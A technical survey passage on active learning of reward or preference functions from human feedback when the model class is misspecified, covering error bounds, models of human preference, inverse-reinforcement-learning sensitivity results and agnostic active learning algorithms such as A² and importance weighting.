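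The first sum on the right contains the noise in the answers. It mostly cancels, and the original argument bounds it by the distance ‖f̃ − g‖ times β, up to a constant. The second sum is new. The gap f* − g is not random, so its contributions can all point the same way. With N questions, the second sum can be as large as ‖f̃ − g‖ · ζ√N. Dividing by the distance leaves, up to constants,

‖f̃ − g‖ ≤ β + ζ√N

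The next step extends this to the items the person never judged. In the original proof, two candidates within a distance β on the N chosen items differ by at most about β · √(d log N / N) on any item in the pool, where d stands for dim(F). Replacing β with the wider radius, and adding ζ for the step from g to f*, gives for every item an error of at most the order of

β · √(d log N / N) + ζ · √(d log N)

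The first term comes from noise and vanishes as the number of questions grows. The √N cancels in the second term, so asking more questions doesn't reduce it. Up to logarithms, an error of about ζ√d remains.

(In the linear class this holds for the questions the original algorithm picks. For classes of other shapes, the designer may have to use the wider radius when choosing them, which requires knowing ζ.)

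A label is certain to be correct only if the total error is smaller than the noise margin Δ, so the proof guarantees correct labels only if ζ√d is well below Δ. This is much stricter than ζ < Δ, which is enough for some function in F to label every item correctly. With 100 features, a margin of 0.3 and a ζ of 0.05, F contains such a function, but the bound on the learner's error is at least 0.5, which exceeds the margin.

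The factor √d comes from extrapolation. Suppose flips have 100 features, and the learner asks only about 100 flips that each show a single feature at strength 1. On each of them, the teacher's probability is 0.01 higher than that of the closest candidate g. With enough answers, the learner fits these 100 probabilities exactly, so it overestimates each feature's contribution by 0.01. On a flip that shows all 100 features at strength 0.1, and where g is exactly right, the learner's prediction is too high by 100 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1, ten times ζ. If the teacher approves that flip 45% of the time, the learner predicts 55% and gets the label wrong.

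Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, prove a closely related guarantee. Their learner looks for the item with the highest reward and observes rewards without noise. Like Kong and Yang's algorithm, it always tries the item on which the remaining candidates disagree most. It keeps every candidate whose total error is at most ε√t after t trials, where ε plays the role of ζ, so the permitted error widens in the same way as in the derivation above. Within 3d · log(1 + 1/(dε²)) trials, it finds an item whose reward falls short of the best by at most

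2ε · (1 + √(3d · log(1 + 1/(dε²))))

which is again ε√d up to logarithms. Their formula has explicit constants, and these matter. With 100 features and an ε of 0.001, it guarantees a reward within about 0.11 of the best after at most 2,763 trials. The product ε√d alone is only 0.01.

### Can a better method avoid the √d?

*Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) considers tasks with H steps in which linear functions of d features approximate the rewards and the environment with an error of order √(H/d). It shows that any learner may need a number of runs that grows exponentially with H, even if it knows exactly how the environment reacts to its actions. Not knowing the reward is therefore enough to make the task intractable.

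Van Roy and Dong explain the construction as a search for a needle in a haystack. A task with 20 steps and two possible actions at each step has 2²⁰, or about a million, possible runs. The teacher approves exactly one of them and always rejects the others. Without further information, a learner has to try about half a million runs on average before it finds the right one.

A lemma that Van Roy and Dong take from Du, Kakade and colleagues implies that about 11,000 features are enough to give each of the million runs a feature vector of length 1, with any two vectors almost perpendicular (their inner product is between −0.1 and 0.1). The candidate whose weights equal the approved run's features then predicts 1 for that run and a value between −0.1 and 0.1 for every other run. So ζ is at most 0.1, and a threshold of 1/2 labels all million runs correctly.

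But the designer can construct these features without knowing which run the teacher approves, so they contain no information about it. The learner still needs about half a million questions. If the teacher's response function were exactly linear in the features, 11,000 well-chosen noise-free answers would determine it. An error of 0.1, which changes no label, means the learner needs almost fifty times as many questions, and the ratio grows quickly with the number of steps.

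The positive and negative results apply to different values of ε√d. For a learner seeking a reward within 1/4 of the best, Van Roy and Dong's guarantee holds if ε√d is at most 1/100. The haystack construction needs ε√d to be at least √(8 ln n), where n is the number of items, which is about 10.5 for a million items. The gap is wide partly because Van Roy and Dong chose 1/100 for simplicity. According to Du, Kakade and colleagues, later upper bounds by Van Roy and Dong and by Lattimore and Szepesvári match the lower bound's dependence on the error and the number of features. A learner can avoid the √d factor, but in the worst case only by asking about a large share of the items.

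How serious the problem is also depends on what counts as success. If one run in a million is approved, a learner that labels every run bad has an excellent error rate. It fails only if it has to find the approved run or, as in Kong and Yang's theorem, label the whole pool correctly. Du, Kakade and colleagues note that their assumptions allow efficient learning if the data distribution is fixed. A learner that must act on what it has learned can't rely on this, because its behaviour determines which runs matter.

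How worrying this is for human feedback depends on the features. Du, Kakade and colleagues argue that the hard cases are not pathological, since almost any way of extracting features admits one. Van Roy and Dong stress that the features in the hard cases are uninformative, and that if a few features produce a small error, they must contain real information about the rewards. Both can be right, because almost any set of features allows for some teacher who would be very hard to learn, but a designer who chose the features to reflect what people care about has a decent chance of facing an easier teacher.

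That chance gets worse as the number of features grows, unless the fit improves fast enough. With 4,096 features, √d is 64, so at a noise margin of 0.3 the closest candidate has to match the person's probabilities to within about 0.005 on every item. Including the constants and logarithms makes the requirement stricter. Adding random features doesn't help, because in the haystack construction the error falls only in proportion to 1/√d, so ζ√d stays the same.

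## How well do the response models in use fit people, and what does a misfit cost?

Realizability fails if a person has no fixed response function, or if she has one that the designer's class doesn't contain. Most of the evidence about people concerns the second case. Some of it points to a problem that realizability doesn't cover, which is that the designer can misread what a person's answers reveal about her goals even when the class fits those answers perfectly.

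### Preferences that run in a circle

Response models built from rewards rank the options, so any class of them excludes a teacher who usually prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of methods for training language models on preferences, lists such cycles among the ways people violate the Bradley–Terry model. It explains that cycles arise when different attributes dominate different comparisons, but gives no figures for how often this happens.

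In the classic experiment, published in 1969, the psychologist Amos Tversky offered people five gambles, ranging from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00. Neighbouring gambles had almost the same chance of winning, so people tended to choose the larger prize. The difference in chances was obvious between the two extremes, and some people switched to the safer gamble, which completed a cycle of preferences.

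Tversky selected eight participants out of 18 because a preliminary test suggested that they might make intransitive choices. Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed his data in 1985 and found a statistically significant violation of transitivity for only one of the eight. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober repeated the experiment in 2011 and argued that the choices fit people whose preferences are transitive at any given moment but change over time. Strong cycles in individuals therefore seem rarer than the experiment's fame suggests.

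A teacher's preferences can form a cycle even when their response probabilities are fixed. Suppose a teacher prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with probability 2/3. No reward function reproduces these probabilities, because the three reward differences around the cycle add up to zero and so can't all be positive. Every candidate reward function therefore gives at least one of the three preferences a probability of 1/2 or less, which means it predicts a tie or the wrong label for that pair. The misspecification level ζ is therefore at least 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6.

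### Annotators pooled into one function

A group can have cyclic preferences even if none of its members does. Suppose one annotator ranks three replies in the order A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If each question goes to one of them at random, the group's response function has this same cycle.

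This function is fixed only while the group and how it divides the work stay the same. If a company replaces half its annotators midway, the order of the questions affects the fit, as it did with the teacher who got stricter as she tired.

Pooling also hides information when realizability holds. Raheja and Pochhi cite a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise comparisons cannot identify the different types of annotator in a group, and that rankings of three or more replies are needed. Consider two groups:

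- In the first group, half the people rank the replies A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A.
- In the second group, half rank them A, C, B and half rank them B, C, A.

In both groups, every pair of replies splits the annotators evenly, so the response function is 1/2 everywhere. A Bradley–Terry class contains this function, with equal rewards for all three replies. But nobody in the first group ranks B last, and nobody in the second ranks C last. Even with the exact response function, a learner can't identify which reply is the compromise.

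### What people compare when they compare behaviour

Designers usually assume that a teacher comparing two clips of a robot adds up the rewards within each clip and tends to choose the larger sum. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call this sum the partial return and doubt that people use it. They propose regret instead, which measures how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best ones available. At each step, regret is the total reward that the best behaviour would still collect minus the total that remains achievable after the robot's action. Both models apply the same logistic curve to the difference between the clips.

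Suppose a robot loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts that a teacher is equally likely to prefer either one. The second clip has a regret of 4, because the robot has wasted two steps and needs two more to undo them. The regret model predicts that the teacher prefers the first clip 98% of the time.

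Knox and colleagues tested the partial return and regret models on workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers compared clips from a game in which a delivery agent moves across a grid. The agent gains 50 points for reaching its destination, loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and loses one or two per step depending on the road surface. The regret model predicted the workers' preferences better, and learning with it led to behaviour that better matched the game's true reward.

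This is direct evidence against a very common response model, although it comes from one simple game in which every action has a predictable result. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise a good action, which is less likely if they lack expertise. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the quality of the decisions or the outcomes, and that training and the interface influence which they judge. If so, changing the instructions can change f*, even with the same person and clips.

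Regret-based answers can nevertheless lie inside the usual class. A clip's regret, with the sign reversed, is the sum of the advantages of its steps, where the advantage is zero for a best action and negative for any other. A teacher who judges by regret therefore answers exactly like one who judges by partial return and whose reward equals the advantage. If the class allows any reward for any step, it contains her response function, and the learner can predict her perfectly.

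*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the mistake of treating the fitted function as the teacher's reward. In principle, this does little harm as long as the environment stays the same, because the best actions still score highest. But if someone moves the goal, the fitted function still gives higher scores to steps towards the old one. A narrower class of functions, such as one with a single weight for each type of road surface, usually can't express the advantage, so the teacher is outside the class after all.

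The partial-return model can also cause trouble when it is correct. Adding the same constant to the reward of every step doesn't change any comparison between clips of equal length. In the goal task, a learner could therefore infer a reward of +1 per step instead of −1, and a robot that maximised it would avoid the goal for as long as possible. Knox and colleagues report that, without a fix, the partial-return model performed catastrophically in grid tasks of this kind, with both simulated and human answers.

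### The right behaviour, read the wrong way

Most research on how much misfit harms learning uses demonstrations. In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner watches a person perform a task and infers her reward from her actions. The studies described below all use such data, and the learner never chooses what to ask. Their figures therefore don't measure this harm under active querying, where the choice of questions can add further error. Demonstrators may also be harder to model, since, as Kaufmann and colleagues note, people often don't demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

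Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which errors in the model of the person are harmless. They assume that the learner has unlimited data and that some reward function makes its model reproduce the observed behaviour exactly, so the behaviour always lies inside the model class and only the inferred reward can be wrong. They count an error as harmless if the inferred reward always leads to the same best behaviour as the true one or, under a stricter definition, if it ranks all possible ways of behaving in the same order.

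Under the optimal model, the person always takes a best action. Under the Boltzmann model, the probability of an action grows exponentially with its long-run value, at a rate set by a temperature parameter. Under the maximal-causal-entropy model, the person maximises her reward plus a weighted bonus for acting unpredictably.

| Assumed model | Deviations that preserve the best behaviour | Deviations that preserve the whole ranking |
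|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None; the model can't guarantee the ranking even when it is correct |
| Boltzmann | Any, as long as the best actions are always the most likely ones and no action has zero probability | A wrong temperature only |
| Maximal causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | A wrong weight on the bonus only |

A learner that uses the Boltzmann model can still identify the best action when the model fits a person poorly. Suppose someone picks the best of four actions 40% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time, however much is at stake. The model's exponential formula fits these choices poorly, but the learner still identifies the best action because it infers that the most frequent action is the most valuable. The model fails for people who make the same mistake most of the time.

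This tolerance depends on a very rich set of reward functions that can reproduce such behaviour exactly. If the set is too narrow, the fit can give wrong labels even when the person's most likely answers are all correct, as in the earlier example with 100 features. For the maximal-causal-entropy model, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) confirms the result in the last column and adds that the error in the weight may depend arbitrarily on the person's reward.

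None of the three models tolerates a wrong assumption about how strongly the person discounts future rewards. If she discounts by 10% per step and passes up a reward now for one that arrives three steps later, the later reward must be at least 1.37 times as large. A learner that assumes a 50% discount per step infers that it is at least eight times as large. Wrong assumptions about how the environment responds to her actions cause similar errors. However, Skalse and Abate's criterion is all-or-nothing, and they expect a slightly wrong discount rate to lead to roughly the right behaviour.

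### How much a small error can distort the reward

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) measures how far the inferred reward is from the true one when the model of the person is wrong. In the paper, θ* denotes the parameters of the person's true reward and θ̃ denotes those the learner infers. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the assumed model is from the person's actual behavior.

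Their first result is negative. For any assumed model, any set of demonstrations and any ε, however small, there is a possible person whose behaviour stays within a divergence of ε from the model in every situation, but for whom the squared error in the reward is more than half the largest possible. The theorem requires a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to fire an engine, and the proof constructs the person as follows:

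1. Fit the assumed model to the demonstrations, which gives θ̃.
2. Choose a θ* far away from θ̃.
3. Let the person behave exactly as the model predicts, unless her reward is θ*.
4. If her reward is θ*, raise the probability density in a tiny window around each demonstrated action to the highest level the model ever reaches.

A learner whose model included these windows would infer θ*, because the demonstrated actions are so likely only under θ*. But the windows can be so narrow that they contain almost no probability, which keeps the divergence below ε.

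Hong and colleagues consider this case unlikely in practice. The construction tailors the person to demonstrations that already exist. Each demonstrated action is the peak of her distribution, but she would almost never take it, because the window excludes even slightly different actions.

Such windows can't occur with yes-or-no answers. If the divergence on a question is at most 0.01, the probability of a yes can be off by at most about 0.07. But where the response curve is flat, the inferred reward can still be far from the true one. Suppose a clean landing is worth 4.6 more than a crash, so a logistic model predicts that the teacher will prefer it 99% of the time, but the teacher prefers it 99.9% of the time. The divergence is only about 0.007, but the learner infers a reward difference of 6.9.

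The second result is an upper bound on the average error:

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · (average divergence between the person and the model)

The bound on the squared error is proportional to the divergence. It requires strong log-concavity, which means the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downwards at a rate of at least c everywhere. Roughly, an action that becomes less likely as a reward parameter rises can't become more likely again as the parameter rises further.

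This natural-sounding condition can fail in very simple tasks. In Hong and colleagues' counterexample, a person navigates a nine-cell grid. Moving up from the centre is best if the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

They require both the person and the assumed model to satisfy the condition. With unlimited data, only the model has to satisfy it, which follows from a short argument that isn't in their paper. A model's average loss on the person's actions can't fall below the unpredictability of those actions. At the true parameters θ*, the assumed model's loss exceeds this minimum by exactly the divergence, so the fitted parameters θ̃ can improve on θ* by at most that amount. If the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least c, then θ̃ and θ* can't be further apart than the bound allows. Requiring the condition only of the model is useful because a designer can check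 her own model's curvature but not a person's.

The constant c can be very small. In the landing example it is about 0.001, so the bound allows an error of up to 3.7 in the reward difference, while the actual error is 2.3. Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence caused by a person's false beliefs about how the environment works, and the factor in that bound can be much worse. In their grid task, with five actions, a discount factor of 0.98 and a largest reward of 3, the bound multiplies the error in the person's beliefs by 75,000.

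Their experimental results look much better than these constants suggest. In three grid tasks they simulated people who underestimate the chance of slipping or who care too little about the future, and in the game Lunar Lander they simulated people who misjudge the effect of the engines. The reward error grew at most in proportion to the divergence. They also collected Lunar Lander demonstrations from ten people, who tended to underestimate gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers blended more of the observed human behaviour into the assumed model, the reward error shrank steadily.

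The human result is encouraging but limited. The ten players' demonstrations were pooled into one simulated player, and each improved model was a mixture that moved straight towards this player. A better theory of human behaviour may instead remove one error and leave another. The learner also had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad, so errors couldn't accumulate across features as they did in the √d example of the previous section.

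### Wrong assumptions about the options

A choice reveals a preference only relative to the alternatives. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she hasn't noticed the cheaper pack. A robot that assumes she saw both packs infers that she likes flashy packaging and high prices.

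They simulated people who demonstrated a path through one of four grids containing lava. Each simulated person chose the best path from a limited set, while the robot assumed a different set. Freedman and colleagues then compared the robot's behaviour with what it would have done had it known the person's real options. The difference in reward, the regret in this study, can be negative, because a wrong assumption sometimes happens to push the robot towards the truth. They ran 24 trials for each kind of error:

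| Who has the best path among their options | The robot's assumed set, compared with the person's | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Too small | 0.040 |
| Both | Too large | −0.040 |
| Both | Partly different | −0.001 |
| Only the robot's assumed set | Too large | 0.228 |
| Only the robot's assumed set | Partly different | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the robot usually behaved just as well with the wrong set. The first two rows mirror each other exactly. If the person would choose the same path from either set, swapping the sets turns a loss into an equal gain. Freedman and colleagues prove that expected regret is then zero if each pair of sets is as likely as its reverse.

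The last row contains the worst results, with a regret of up to 24.7 in one trial. Suppose a person has only two bad paths and chooses the one with slightly less lava. If the robot assumes that all her other options were shorter and safer, her choice looks like the worst one available, and the robot infers that she wants long paths through lava. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, because a set that includes the person's real alternatives makes the robot less likely to infer the opposite of what she wants.

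Comparisons avoid much of this problem because the learner chooses the two options. But the problem can return if the teacher overlooks part of what she is shown. For example, if she reads only the first paragraph of each of two long replies, the learner still treats her answer as a comparison of the full replies.

### People who are trying to teach

A person who knows that a robot is learning from her may act differently to make her goal clear. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) compare a literal person, who only pursues her goal, with a pedagogic one, who also tries to be informative. A robot is likewise called literal or pedagogic, depending on which kind of person it assumes it is learning from.

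In their example, a robot must learn whether it may walk on grass. A literal person who doesn't mind the grass walks on it half the time, while a pedagogic one always does, to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot considers both rules equally likely and then sees someone take the pavement. If it assumes the person is literal, it assigns a ban on grass a probability of 2/3. If it assumes the person is pedagogic, it assigns the ban a probability of 1, which is the worse mistake if the person was in fact literal and didn't mind the grass.

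Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry holds whenever the person and robot share the same payoff. A literal robot does at least as well with a pedagogic person as with a literal one, because the pedagogic person changes her behaviour only in ways that help that robot. With a literal person, the literal robot does at least as well as a pedagogic robot, because it responds optimally to her. A robot that mistakes a pedagogic person for a literal one therefore does at least as well as a robot that makes the opposite mistake.

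They then used demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 Mechanical Turk workers. Some workers were paid only for their own moves on a grid of coloured tiles, while others were also paid for how well a learner did after watching them. The robot had to infer which of three colours were dangerous. The pedagogic robot did significantly worse with literal workers than the literal robot did with pedagogic ones, as the theory predicts. But the pedagogic robot also did slightly, though not significantly, worse than the literal one when the workers were trying to teach.

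Part of the reason is that people vary. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of the workers in the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal one, so the mixture explains only part of the gap, and real teachers must also differ from the model in other ways.

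The pedagogic model predicted the teaching group's behaviour better than the literal model did, but using it didn't help the robot infer the reward. Milli and Dragan use a small example to show that a model can be better at predicting actions but worse for inferring goals. They compare two models on nine observations of people with one of two goals. The first makes the observed actions four times as likely as the second does, but the second gives the correct goals a joint probability of about 0.15, compared with 0.125 for the first. (The printed formula for the second model has an extra factor of 2/3.) The first model predicts common actions well, but it can't be used to distinguish the goals when someone takes the one action that people with either goal take.

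Designers often choose a response model by how well it predicts answers that weren't used to fit it. This is the right test for Kong and Yang's labelling task, because the learner only has to predict the teacher's usual answers. But when a robot will use the learned reward function in a new environment, the model that predicts answers best may not be the one that recovers what the person wants.

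## What can be guaranteed without the assumption?

Without realizability, a learner can still be guaranteed to do about as well as the best classifier in its class, a goal called agnostic learning. If that classifier has error rate ν, the learner must find one with error rate at most ν + ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. This doesn't guarantee that the learner will predict the person well, because the class may contain no classifier that does.

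This guarantee is weaker than Kong and Yang's theorem, which covers every label in the pool. If ν is 0.1 because the class fits the teacher badly, an agnostic learner can meet the guarantee and still mislabel a tenth of the flips. A robot that plans for the highest reward may then seek out bad flips that are mislabeled as good.

The number ν also includes error from inconsistent answers. If a teacher gives her usual answer 80% of the time, ν is 0.2 even when her response function is in F.

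Agnostic learning still assumes that a person's way of answering stays fixed. In *Agnostic Active Learning*, Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford (2006) make no assumption about why answers contradict the hypothesis class, but they assume that each pair of item and answer is drawn independently from a fixed distribution. A teacher who gets stricter as she tires violates this assumption.

### Why one contradiction is not enough

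Suppose again that the teacher rejects the lowest 30% of flips, approves the next 40% and rejects the top 30%, but that the list is now very long. (The examples with flips are again original calculations.) The learner considers only rules that approve everything above some cutoff. The best such rule puts the cutoff at 30% and gets the top 30% of flips wrong. A learner that discards a rule after one contradiction will discard the best rule as soon as it asks about a flip in the top 30%.

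It could instead keep a score for each rule and discard the worst. But an active learner asks mostly about certain flips, and the best rule overall may do badly on those. Balcan and colleagues call this the main challenge of the agnostic case. Their algorithm A² (for "agnostic active") solves it by comparing rules only on random items from the region where the surviving rules disagree:

1. Draw random items from the region of disagreement and ask about them.
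2. For every surviving rule, compute a lower and an upper bound on its error rate in that region.
3. Discard a rule only if its lower bound is above the smallest upper bound of any rule.
4. When the region has shrunk by half, start again with new questions in the smaller region.
5. Stop when the uncertainty about the best error rate in the region, multiplied by the region's share of all items, is at most ε.

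Outside the region, all surviving rules give the same labels and so make the same mistakes. The learner can ignore those items without favouring any rule.

In the example, the first region is the whole list. Suppose the learner asks about enough random flips to know each rule's error rate to within 4 percentage points. This takes about 600 answers for a single rule, and more for all of them at once. The upper bound on the best rule's error rate is then about 34%, so the learner discards rules with error rates above 38%, including the rule that rejects everything, which is wrong 40% of the time. Only cutoffs between 22% and 38% remain, and they disagree on 16% of the list. To compare them to within one point overall, the learner only needs to know their error rates in this region to within about six points.

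Inside the region, the teacher's answers fit a cutoff at 30% perfectly, so the remaining steps are fast. A² finds the best cutoff rule, whereas Cohn, Atlas and Ladner's procedure rejects every flip in three of seven runs.

Balcan and colleagues point out that A² can sometimes identify a nearly best rule with fewer answers than it would need to measure that rule's error rate. Measuring an error rate of 30% to within one percentage point, for example, takes about 8,000 random answers. A² can therefore guarantee that a rule is close to the best in its class without establishing whether the rule is accurate.

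A² provably never needs many more answers than passive learning, and in some cases it needs only on the order of log(1/ε) answers. For cutoffs, this faster rate requires ε to be more than 16 times ν. If ν = 0.1, ε would have to exceed 1.6, which is impossible for an error rate, so the faster rate applies only to teachers who almost fit the class.

### Correcting for the choice of questions

A second approach lets the learner ask about some items more often than others, then weights the answers to correct for this. In *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008), items arrive one at a time. The learner chooses a probability p for each item, asks about it with that probability, and counts any answer 1/p times. If p is a quarter, for example, an answer counts four times. On average, each item therefore has the same influence as it would if the learner asked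 about every item.

This repairs the earlier example with two types of flip, where an even mix of questions led a learner that fits a single probability to label everything good. Type A, which makes up 30% of the pool, has an approval rate of 90%, and type B has one of 20%. To get an even mix from the stream, the learner must ask about every flip of type A and three out of seven of type B. Each answer about type B therefore counts 7/3 times:

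(50 × 0.9 + 50 × 7/3 × 0.2) / (50 + 50 × 7/3) = 0.41

This is the figure that random questions gave, so the learner now labels everything bad, which is the best a single probability can do.

The correction works only if every item has some chance of selection. Kong and Yang's algorithm does not select items at random. In the one-feature example, it asks only about flips at the two ends, and no weight can make up for answers it never collects. Very small chances are also a problem, because one answer with a weight of 1,000 can outweigh all the rest. Under the simplest guarantee, the learner may need up to 2/p² times as many labels as a passive one, where p is the smallest selection probability it uses. For p = 0.1, that is 200 times as many.

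Beygelzimer and colleagues therefore set the probability of requesting a label according to how much the surviving candidates differ on an item, so that even in the worst case the method needs close to the same number of labels as passive learning. In their experiments with stored labels, a simpler version based on decision trees was about as accurate as passive learning on five standard data sets and used between 40% and 82% of the labels. The largest difference in accuracy was three points in favour of the active version, on a test set of only 230 cases. The method saved labels, but far fewer than binary search does.

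This scheme still discards candidates. In *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints*, Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues (2010) object that a single mishap, such as a modelling failure, can exclude the best candidate forever. Their learner keeps every candidate. For each new item, it finds the candidate that best fits the weighted answers, and the best-fitting candidate that labels the item differently. If the two fit about equally well, it asks for the label. Otherwise, it asks with a probability roughly inversely proportional to the square of the difference in fit.

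Because the selection probabilities are recorded with the answers, the answers also give unbiased estimates for candidates outside the original class. A designer who later decides that F was too narrow can fit a different class to the same answers, which is a large advantage when a person had to supply them.

### What the weaker promise costs

Kääriäinen proved in 2006 that agnostic learning has an unavoidable price. For any class and any ν larger than ε, there is a case in which every active learner needs on the order of ν²/ε² questions. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford raised this to

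dν²/ε²

where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of items that the class can label in every possible way. Their proof covers ν up to 1/4 and ε up to half of ν.

The construction starts with d items that the class can label in every possible way. One item makes up most of the pool, and the teacher always approves it. The other items make up the rest, and on each of them she leans only slightly towards yes or no. The direction of each lean is random, so her answer about one item reveals nothing about the next, and the learner has to discover most of the directions.

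For ν = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the contested items make up 24% of the pool, and she gives her more frequent answer about 58% of the time. The best classifier is then wrong on 42% of her answers about these items, which is 10% of all her answers. To identify one lean with 95% confidence, a learner needs about 95 answers. A passive learner needs about four times as many questions in total, because 76% of its questions go to the item on which she always says yes. This is where active learning saves. (The constants in the proof are much smaller than these figures suggest, so it guarantees only about one question per contested item.)

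Up to constants, passive learning costs dν/ε² in such cases. The last column of the table gives the cost for a class that contains a perfect classifier and also allows logarithmic growth:

| Best-in-class error ν | Target ε | Passive, dν/ε² | Active, dν²/ε² | If ν were 0, favourable class, d · log(1/ε) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1,000d | 100d | 5d |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 100,000d | 10,000d | 7d |
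| 0.02 | 0.01 | 200d | 4d | 5d |

With d = 20 and the values in the first row, a passive learner needs on the order of 20,000 answers and an active learner 2,000, or 100 in the noise-free case. Most projects that use human teachers can comfortably collect only the last of these amounts. Reducing ε by a factor of ten has little effect in the noise-free case but multiplies both agnostic figures by 100.

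The last column applies only to the few classes with a finite star number. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (2026) points out that some other classes allow logarithmic growth if the learner may construct its own items. That is less useful when people do the labelling, because hired humans have difficulty labelling artificial examples, as Balcan and colleagues note.

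The difficulty in the lower bound comes entirely from a nearly undecided teacher, not from a wrong class, since the class used in the proof contains the best possible classifier. The teacher's noise margin is about ε/ν, so the bound is about d/Δ² in Kong and Yang's notation. A stricter ε raises the bound only because the proof then uses a less decided teacher, whereas Kong and Yang fix the margin in advance. An agnostic learner assumes only that some rule has an error rate of ν, so its guarantee must cover the most indecisive teacher this allows.

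### Does active learning always help?

A lower bound doesn't show that any algorithm achieves it. For almost two decades, general guarantees for agnostic active learning contained an extra factor, usually the disagreement coefficient θ. The leading term was then about θdν²/ε², which is no better than passive learning once θ reaches 1/ν, or 10 when ν = 0.1. For some classes, θ has no upper limit.

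*Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) removes this factor from the leading term. For every class, the leading term is smaller than the number of labels passive learning needs, by a factor proportional to ν. So even classes that gain nothing from active learning in the noise-free case, such as unrestricted bands, gain from it when ν is above zero. According to *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026), the algorithm isolates the parts of the pool that contribute most to the variance of the error estimates.

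The "always" in the title refers to the leading term, which dominates when ε is small compared with ν. Other terms can matter more when the class is nearly right. For example, unrestricted bands have d = 2, so the leading term is about 8 when ν = 0.02 and ε = 0.01. But even without noise, every learner needs on the order of 1/ε = 100 questions for this class, so any bound that also covers ν = 0 must contain a term at least that large.

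The theorem also bounds the number of questions, but not the computing time needed to choose them. Earlier agnostic algorithms typically had to list every candidate in the class, which is impossible for most classes in use.

The saving is also modest compared with that of binary search. A factor proportional to 0.1 might reduce 20,000 questions to 2,000, and the saving disappears as ν approaches 1/2. Larger savings require further conditions on the teacher, the class or the score.

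### Rare near-ties

One condition keeps the best possible classifier in the class but drops the requirement that f* itself be there. It also requires near-ties to be rare, as in Kong and Yang's appendix. Hanneke and colleagues limit the share of items within t of a tie to a constant times

t^(α/(1 − α))

for some α between 0 and 1. This is known as Tsybakov noise. They prove that passive learning then needs on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε^(2−α) labels, which removes a logarithmic factor that had separated the upper and lower bounds for about twenty years.

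The logistic teacher from earlier satisfies this condition with the linear class. The class doesn't contain her response function, but it can separate good flips from bad ones correctly, which the condition still requires. If flips are spread evenly over the range, α is 1/2. For ε = 0.01, the formula then gives 1,000d labels, while Hanneke and Yang's earlier results for active learning give about 100d.

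### Permission to abstain

Most active learners tend to query near-ties, where the teacher's answers contain the least information. A designer can prevent this by letting the learner decline to label an item. Suppose a wrong label has a penalty of 1, a right one has none, and an abstention has a penalty slightly below the 0.5 expected from a coin toss, say 0.45. If the teacher approves a flip 52% of the time, even the better label has an expected penalty of 0.48, so the learner does better to abstain and doesn't have to determine which label she favors.

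The lower bound's construction fails if the learner can abstain. For ν = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, abstaining on all the contested items gives a loss of 0.24 × 0.45 = 0.108, which is within ε of the best classifier's loss of 0.1. The learner still has to find out that these items are close to ties, but the number of answers this takes depends on the penalty for abstaining, not on ε. Abstaining saves few or no answers at ε = 0.01, but at ε = 0.001 a learner that must label everything needs on the order of 10,000 answers per item, compared with a few hundred for one that may abstain.

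Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy proved in 2021 that a learner allowed to abstain can achieve exponential savings in labels without any assumption about the distribution of items and answers. This holds when the penalty for abstaining is below 1/2 by a fixed amount and exponential savings are possible in the corresponding realizable problem. The result doesn't help classes that lack those savings in the realizable problem.

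*Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* obtains exponential label savings with an efficient algorithm, but under the stronger condition that the true probability function is in the class. Abstention removes the need for a noise margin, but the algorithm still relies on realizability. It abstains only where the true probability is close to 1/2, not on easy items. The extension to misspecified classes requires the misspecification ζ to be at most some small κ, so it doesn't cover a class that is badly wrong on even one item.

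Whether abstention helps depends on what happens to the unlabelled items. A moderator can pass a doubtful text to a colleague, but Kong and Yang's program needs a reward for every item before it can plan. The designer would therefore have to choose a reward for the unlabelled items, for instance by treating them all as bad. A robot would then avoid the unlabelled flips, including those the teacher slightly prefers.

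### Convex classes

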